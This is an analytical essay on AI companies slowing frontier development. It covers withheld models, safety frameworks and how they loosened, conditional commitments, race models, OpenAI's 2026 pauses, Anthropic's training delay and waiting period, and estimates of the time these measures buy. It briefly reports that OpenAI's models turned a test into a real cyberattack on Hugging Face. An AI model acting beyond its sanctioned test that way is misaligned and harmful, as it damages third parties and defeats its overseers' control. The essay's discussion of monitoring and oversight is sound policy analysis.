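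OpenAI was probably only a few months behind Anthropic. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in July a test of OpenAI's models turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Both events suggest that Anthropic's lead was short, though neither is a direct comparison with Mythos.

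However, defenders keep their head start if a rival restricts access in the same way, because criminals need a model they can use. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to Mythos, defenders had until about October or November.

By then Anthropic had changed its approach, releasing a newer model in two forms on November 9. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. This approach gives up fewer ordinary sales than restricting the whole model, but it depends on the safeguards working.

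Three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Customers can still buy the existing models, so Anthropic loses only the extra sales from a newer model by pausing releases. The size of that loss will depend on what its rivals release. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

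The benefit also depends on what rivals do. If another company releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, the people Anthropic was trying to stop will use that one, and some of its ordinary customers will probably follow. Amodei announced the release pause only on November 30, so it is too early to say whether any of this will happen. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic could end it early if a rival started to pull ahead.

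### Whether restraint cost market share

Anthropic's revenue shows no sign so far of a heavy penalty for refusing the Pentagon's terms. It earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 刘, while OpenAI, which signed, earned $6.7 billion, up from $5.7 billion in the first quarter. At the end of July, Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year.

Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million Pentagon agreement comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic earned in the second quarter. The threat to its other customers was much more serious, but Lin's order had suspended most of it before the quarter began, so these figures can't show what the government's full set of measures would have cost.

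They also don't show that restraint helps a company commercially. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, many of which use Claude to write software, and it did not hold back from that market. It could have grown quickly because its models were good at that work, regardless of what it refused to do for the military. The two companies also differ in their products, prices and customers, so comparing their revenue can't isolate the effect of one policy.

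Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. If he is right, it would have earned even more by holding back less, at least in the short run. But he also claims that careful practices attract recruits, and this could have increased revenue if better researchers produced the models that customers wanted. Nobody can say which effect was larger without knowing how many recruits came for that reason and what they contributed.

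Success may also have made restraint possible. A company growing this fast can afford to lose a $200 million contract, while a small defense startup that refused the same terms might have gone out of business. Comparing only the best-known survivors would miss such startups. Anthropic's recovery since 2022 shows that a developer can let a rival release first and still overtake it in revenue within four years, but both companies were selling into a market growing fast enough for a latecomer to find new customers.

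## AI developers' promises to stop, and whether they spread

Besides refusing customers and holding back finished models, AI developers have since 2023 published promises about models they have not built yet. These documents, known as frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it must do before going further if a model has them. A company that publishes one usually hopes its rivals will do the same, so much of the benefit would come through the indirect effects, S.

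### What a framework promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, to hack, and to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks these abilities because they could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for misuse. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that point OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. It had not yet worked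 out what these safeguards should be, so it promised to halt further development until it had.

OpenAI largely judges its own models. An internal group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

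### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year.

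Some of this was clearly copying. OpenAI notes in its framework that two of its internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and that it drew on Meta's framework to decide which abilities to track. But the surge in 2025 followed the promise in Seoul, so it wasn't all due to Anthropic's example. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

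Publishing a framework is easier than changing conduct, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program showed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks differ in where they set thresholds, how often companies test, and whether a company might have to delete a dangerous model or only pause its development. But there is some evidence that conduct has changed. Anthropic built filters to block dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons, as its own policy required, and the company says some others have introduced similar ones.

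### How the promises loosened

Anthropic's promise to stop always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. It let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

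OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It divided its other measures into those it would take whatever its rivals did and those it only recommended for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model became a recommendation. Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. But Williams and Freund point out that it had previously planned for strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals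 were lax, and now planned for weaker ones that it would strengthen if rivals strengthened theirs or if it had a clear lead.

Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because it feared falling behind less careful developers. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

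Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcomed its new plan to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

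Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model even though it no longer promised to pause. The weaker policy didn't keep the company from holding back, but it gave outsiders less reason to expect a delay.

### When a promise depends on the laxest rival

Conditional commitments helped in the vaccine-market experiment, where people promised to stay out if enough others did. A promise to be careful unless a rival is careless can have the opposite effect, because one careless firm can release all the others from their promises.

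Suppose five developers rate their safeguards from 0 to 10. Four are at 8, and each has promised only to stay above its laxest rival. If the fifth releases a model with safeguards rated 2, the other four can all drop to 3 without breaking their promises. If they had instead promised to stay above the average of their rivals, each would have to stay above 6.5 as long as the other three stayed at 8.

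OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent such a collapse, but it relies on the same reasoning as the replacement argument. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, the diversion ratio, D, is close to 1, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm and lowering them would add little. But every developer can reason this way in turn. If five companies, one after another, each raise the risk by 5 percent because they consider that too small to matter, the total risk rises by 28 percent.

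Anthropic listed its own conditional commitments in the February policy. They concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and safeguards more generally:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| No competitor is close to having a highly capable model, but Anthropic has one or soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
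| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which one competitor is careless. If four of Anthropic's five rivals had strong safeguards and the fifth did not, neither promise to delay would apply. This situation is likely because the leading developers are so close together. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic says it had revised the policy three more times by late May, which shows how easily a company can change a voluntary promise.

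### Two races at once

The last row of the table is a written version of Amodei's Race to the Top. He says customers, the media and recruits sometimes make rivals more interested in a good practice. But he concedes that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety, and draws its rivals into both races. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can raise its rivals' standards.

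That last point reduces the benefit Anthropic can claim for being in front. Suppose safety research removes 3 percent of the remaining risk each month until dangerous models arrive. If a leading company's example reduces risk by 10 percent, it does as much as about three and a half months of research. But if the company could have achieved a 7 percent reduction from second place, taking the lead added only 3 points, or about one month of research. Taking the lead would then increase risk if it brought dangerous models forward by more than a month. These figures are hypothetical because nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei and Mowshowitz would need to know both to settle their disagreement.

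Mowshowitz likes the idea of recruits telling companies what they value, but he thinks someone who wants a job at Anthropic may praise a safety practice mainly to fit in. Other companies could then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting "embedded evaluators", people from outside organizations, such as the AI testing group METR, who have much the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

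Conditional promises require companies to know whether their rivals are holding back, and evaluators could help them find out. One company has publicly adopted the practice of using evaluators, so outsiders can also test the Race to the Top by watching whether others follow.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

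The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

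Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps" to Anthropic's. But an auditor may visit only occasionally and see only what the company chooses to show, while an embedded evaluator is always there. None of the published deadlines requires a company to accept embedded evaluators.

The accord is also weak evidence for Amodei's view of how good practices spread. The government brought the companies together, and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had given them all a reason to accept more checks. Stronger evidence would be a rival giving evaluators the same access without government pressure and saying that it was losing recruits or customers to Anthropic.

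### Employees ask for a way to slow down together

Many people inside these companies think that competition makes it too hard to slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement first published in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warn that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control it. They say every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

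The statement calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that governments and companies have the option later. It doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Common knowledge could matter a good deal if each company is waiting for the others because it underestimates how much they care, as the traders in the vaccine experiment did with their peers. A public list of names can correct that mistake, but it doesn't commit the signers' employers to anything.

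In September, Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but he stressed that "pacing" did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). That month he also told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes the related argument that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

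### What the companies proposed on November 30

On November 30 both companies published proposals, but only Anthropic's called for legislation. Amodei asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

This went well beyond Amodei's request in June, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to airplanes and proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful ones before release. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Both proposals partly answer Williams and Freund's criticism of the February policy. They had argued that if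 Anthropic believed no company could solve the problem alone, it should have been pushing harder for regulation.

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked other AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from being left behind, and said that its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

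The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until developers settle those questions, they can all support the idea without giving anything up. OpenAI had asked for binding rules earlier. Its September request included independent assessments, incident reporting and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

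### Whether such laws would protect incumbents

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that serve its own interests. The concern is reasonable, because an established firm can profit from a law that raises its rivals' costs. If tests, auditors and evaluators cost each developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its revenue on them at its July rate of sales, while a startup with $100 million in sales would spend 20 percent.

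Part of Anthropic's reply is in the details of its proposals. Mandatory testing would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Anthropic's February policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits just for complying with AI regulations. A company mainly seeking protection would probably want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei on both.

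These details answer the charge better for small developers than for new companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because a startup training its first frontier model could cross the computing threshold before it had much revenue. A law that capped how quickly every company could improve its models would also help today's leaders stay ahead, but if the law instead capped how capable models could become, as OpenAI's proposal would, companies that were behind could catch up while the leaders waited.

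## What slowing one AI developer's training achieves

When one company slows its AI development alone, the time gained depends mainly on how far behind the other companies are. A law that slowed AI development could make the leading companies wait together.

### The lead and the delay

Suppose the leading developer is L weeks ahead of the next one on the way to some dangerous capability, and it delays its work by d weeks. The date on which anyone first reaches that capability moves by at most

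**the smaller of d and L**

If the leading developer slows its training, it can delay the date when anyone first reaches a given capability, but only by the length of its lead. After that, the closest rival gets there on its own schedule, and further delay postpones only the leader's own arrival. If a follower slows down, that date doesn't change, because the leader was going to get there first.

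| Who delays by six weeks | First arrival moves by | Who arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The leader, with a rival two weeks behind | 2 weeks | The rival, by 4 weeks |
| The leader, with a rival two months behind | 6 weeks | The leader, by almost 3 weeks |
| A follower | Nothing | The leader |
| The leader and a rival two weeks behind, with a third developer three months behind | 6 weeks | The leader, by 2 weeks |

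If the leader delays its training by six weeks and its closest rival is two weeks behind, the first model with the dangerous capability arrives only two weeks later than it otherwise would have. That model is the rival's, with the rival's safeguards. If most of the danger comes from the first such model, the delay is worthwhile only if the rival is nearly as careful as the leader. If the rival is two months behind, the leader stays ahead and loses only part of its lead.

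A follower's delay can still help indirectly, because it lengthens the leader's lead. If a developer two weeks behind pauses for two weeks, the leader can spend up to four weeks on safety without falling behind, though it could also keep going at full speed.

### What the formula leaves out

The true delay is often shorter than the announced one, because research continues. A company that puts off a large training run can keep testing ideas on small models and use what it learns when the run starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls these stored-up improvements an "algorithmic overhang". If the improvements recover half the lost time, a six-week delay counts as three weeks in the formula.

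Followers also learn from leaders, which can make a delay more effective. They read the leader's papers, hire its staff and sometimes train their models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. If a follower is two months behind only because it takes two months to copy the leader's work, then when the leader waits six months, the follower has nothing new to copy and has to wait too. The limit of L applies only to rivals that could make the same advances by themselves.

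If someone steals the leading developer's newest model, a lead of several months disappears at once. Time spent on better security can therefore protect more of the lead than the delay uses up.

A rival that already uses all its chips can't speed up just because the leader has paused, and it may be unable to serve all the leader's customers. But a developer that left its own chips idle during a pause might be tempted to lease them to rivals, which would speed those rivals up. Commenters on the forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* pointed out that xAI had been leasing computing capacity to its competitors.

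### A model of a race

The formula treats each developer's speed as fixed, but a developer that fears losing may cut its precautions to go faster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster.

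In a simple version, capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each team cares only about winning safely itself. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team. For example, a leader at 0.8 with a rival at 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level the rival could win by taking no precautions. With n teams, the average gap between the top two, and so the average level of safety, is 1/(n + 1).

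Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which is worth 0.01 × s. But it loses 0.01 of safety in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s is 1/n.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows |
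|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The danger rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know. A team that knows it is weak has a strong incentive to drop its precautions, which forces stronger teams to drop some of theirs. In this version, each team needs to know only its own capability to produce the same averages as in the right-hand column.

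The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the winner takes everything, that safety precautions always slow a team down, and that teams can't make agreements. The danger also falls when skill matters more than cutting corners. If capabilities varied twice as much, two teams that knew nothing about either team's capabilities would take every precaution.

The result on information seems to count only against telling AI companies more about how capable their rivals are, which they can already estimate from public test scores. Conditional promises require companies to know how careful their rivals are. Outside evaluators could report on a company's safeguards without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough.

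### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September, after safety problems with its own models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the summer pause was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release while it tested and strengthened its research systems. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. As of publication on August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

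The pause partly tested whether OpenAI would keep its written promises. Its safety framework called for a halt at the "Critical" threshold, which its forthcoming Astra model may have reached, but the company continued Astra training and tests that met its new security requirements. It paused a significant number of other tasks until they could meet those requirements.

Some of the new safeguards will slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. It now runs automated monitors on much of its training and testing, and estimates that they add about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. If a developer had a fixed number of chips and monitored everything they did, it would get about a sixth less done. Over 12 weeks, it would lose as much work as in a two-week pause. OpenAI should lose less than that because it doesn't monitor everything.

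OpenAI was probably behind Anthropic at the time, at least in hacking ability. If so, its pause didn't delay the first model to reach any given level of that ability. It gave Anthropic a little more room to pause too, but Anthropic didn't. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

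Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The company didn't expect its rivals to stop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

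### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

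The announcement came more than three months after Anthropic said it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's. OpenAI's example may have made a delay easier to defend, but Anthropic attributed the delay to a higher standard of its own, so this is weak evidence that one pause leads to another.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The concern is a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one faster than people can check the results. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

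A waiting period, unlike a delay in training, begins after the new model exists. The company can test the model for safety, but its capabilities researchers have to keep using the previous one for a while. How much research the company loses depends on how much the new model would speed it up. If research would be 20 percent faster with the new model than with the old one, a 14-day wait loses just under three days of research at the old speed. If it would be three times as fast, the same wait loses 28 days. The rule therefore slows research only a little while models improve gradually, and more once a single new model can greatly speed up the work.

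### How much time these measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

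Lifland expects the waiting period to achieve more. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days.

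| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
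| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The estimates are consistent with one another, but Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their work isn't an independent check. The delays are longer for later milestones because each new AI model has its own wait, and a model that arrives late also starts helping with its successor late. The total delay is still less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Six generations with a 14-day wait each would add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure.

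The delay depends as much on who waits as on how long they wait. The longer waits come from Amodei's proposed law, which would bind every frontier developer in the United States. For these waits, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. The 14-day wait is a promise by Anthropic alone. It can delay the first superintelligence anywhere by 37 days only if every developer less than 37 days behind Anthropic also waits. If Anthropic waits alone and a rival is two weeks behind, the delay is at most two weeks.

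Even the longer waits gain less time than Amodei has hoped for. Gould and Bostock quote his September essay, in which he argued that an extra "year or two" before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, the wait would have to last almost six months to gain one year.

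### How far behind the other developers are

Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

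These figures measure different things. A model can do well on general benchmarks and still be poor at hacking, which may explain why Epoch AI's gap is longer than Raschka's. Raschka also compared only models that the public could use. Leading developers often have better models they haven't released, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, so open-weight models trail the best models by more than the three months he found.

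If all the American frontier companies slowed down together, the next developer would probably be Chinese, and L would be between about three months and a year. That limits what American restraint can achieve alone, whether voluntary or required by law. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so he wants an international agreement. If China refused one, he would have American companies use all of L for safety, resuming development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

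Misuse by criminals may depend most on when an open-weight model catches up. A delay by Anthropic changes that date only if the makers of open-weight models learn from what Anthropic does. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post by StanislavKrym, suspects that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If so, a delay by a leading developer may now slow its followers less than it once did, because they have been copying less.

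### Whether Anthropic gave up much

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, while the AI Futures Project's model suggests it hardly matters. Both can be right, because the two claims concern different effects of the delay. If the next Claude comes out six weeks late, Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales and perhaps some customers to a rival's newer model. But its researchers can keep making discoveries at nearly the usual rate, so dangerous capabilities would arrive only a few days later.

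That is a poor trade if the only aim is to gain time. But Anthropic could improve its security and alignment even if the date didn't move, and the few days gained would then be an added benefit.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay. The announcement also proposed laws that would bind its rivals too, so the rise doesn't show whether investors thought the delay alone would cost the company much.

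Others have doubted that Anthropic gave up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. The "delay" would then be part of its normal schedule. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with could also check whether it had planned to start the run in November and how it used its chips after postponing it.

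### The case that it is too little

Olle Häggström thinks the waiting period is trivial, and he had already argued that Amodei's September proposals were too weak. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50, and he thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

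The comparison is consistent with the estimates for a 14-day wait, none of which is much longer than a month. But unlike a driver who stops, a company that stops is still in danger from its rivals, as is everyone else. It makes sense for a company to stop alone only if doing so persuades its rivals to stop, or if it is no more careful than they are.

Dearnaley gives an example of why Anthropic might refuse to stop. Suppose the company believes that things will go well 80 percent of the time if it leads the race, but only 60 percent of the time if someone else does. Stopping alone lowers the odds of a good outcome by 20 points unless it changes what others do. If a worldwide pause would raise those odds to 95 percent, stopping is the better choice only if the chance that it leads to such a pause is above 57 percent. These numbers depend on Anthropic's belief that it is the careful firm.

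A short pause risks less. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, written several months before the November announcement, proposed that the company stop capabilities work for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders verify that it had stopped. The post argued that this would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had said they would stop if others did, and that developers further back couldn't catch up much in that time.

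Commenters replied that Anthropic could make such a gesture only once, and that the gesture was unlikely to start a global pause. One thought it would work better later, when more researchers at other companies were worried. Another contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which had a specific reason that outsiders could understand. A pause over a general fear of losing control, followed by a restart after little had been achieved, might persuade fewer people.

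### What a small step can teach

The waiting period may be more useful as a chance to practice the technique than for the delay it causes. Lifland values the practice too, but also thinks the delay is large enough to matter. A rule against using a new model for research is hard to apply because training produces a series of intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and someone has to decide which of them counts as the new model and when its wait begins.

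Under one of annawang's proposals, developers would send an auditor a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each checkpoint. For a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and later as many as 90, they could use the checkpoint only for safety testing and further training. If the wait also blocked further training, developers would have a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements would build up for the next run. In an emergency, the auditor could let a developer use a new model early, for example to counter a model that was already causing harm.

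Anthropic could find out within a few model releases whether its staff keep to the wait, how much it slows their research, and whether two weeks is long enough to find serious problems. If the company published the answers, lawmakers would have more evidence for choosing between 14, 60 and 90 days, and rivals would know how much a wait slows research before they had to decide whether to adopt one.
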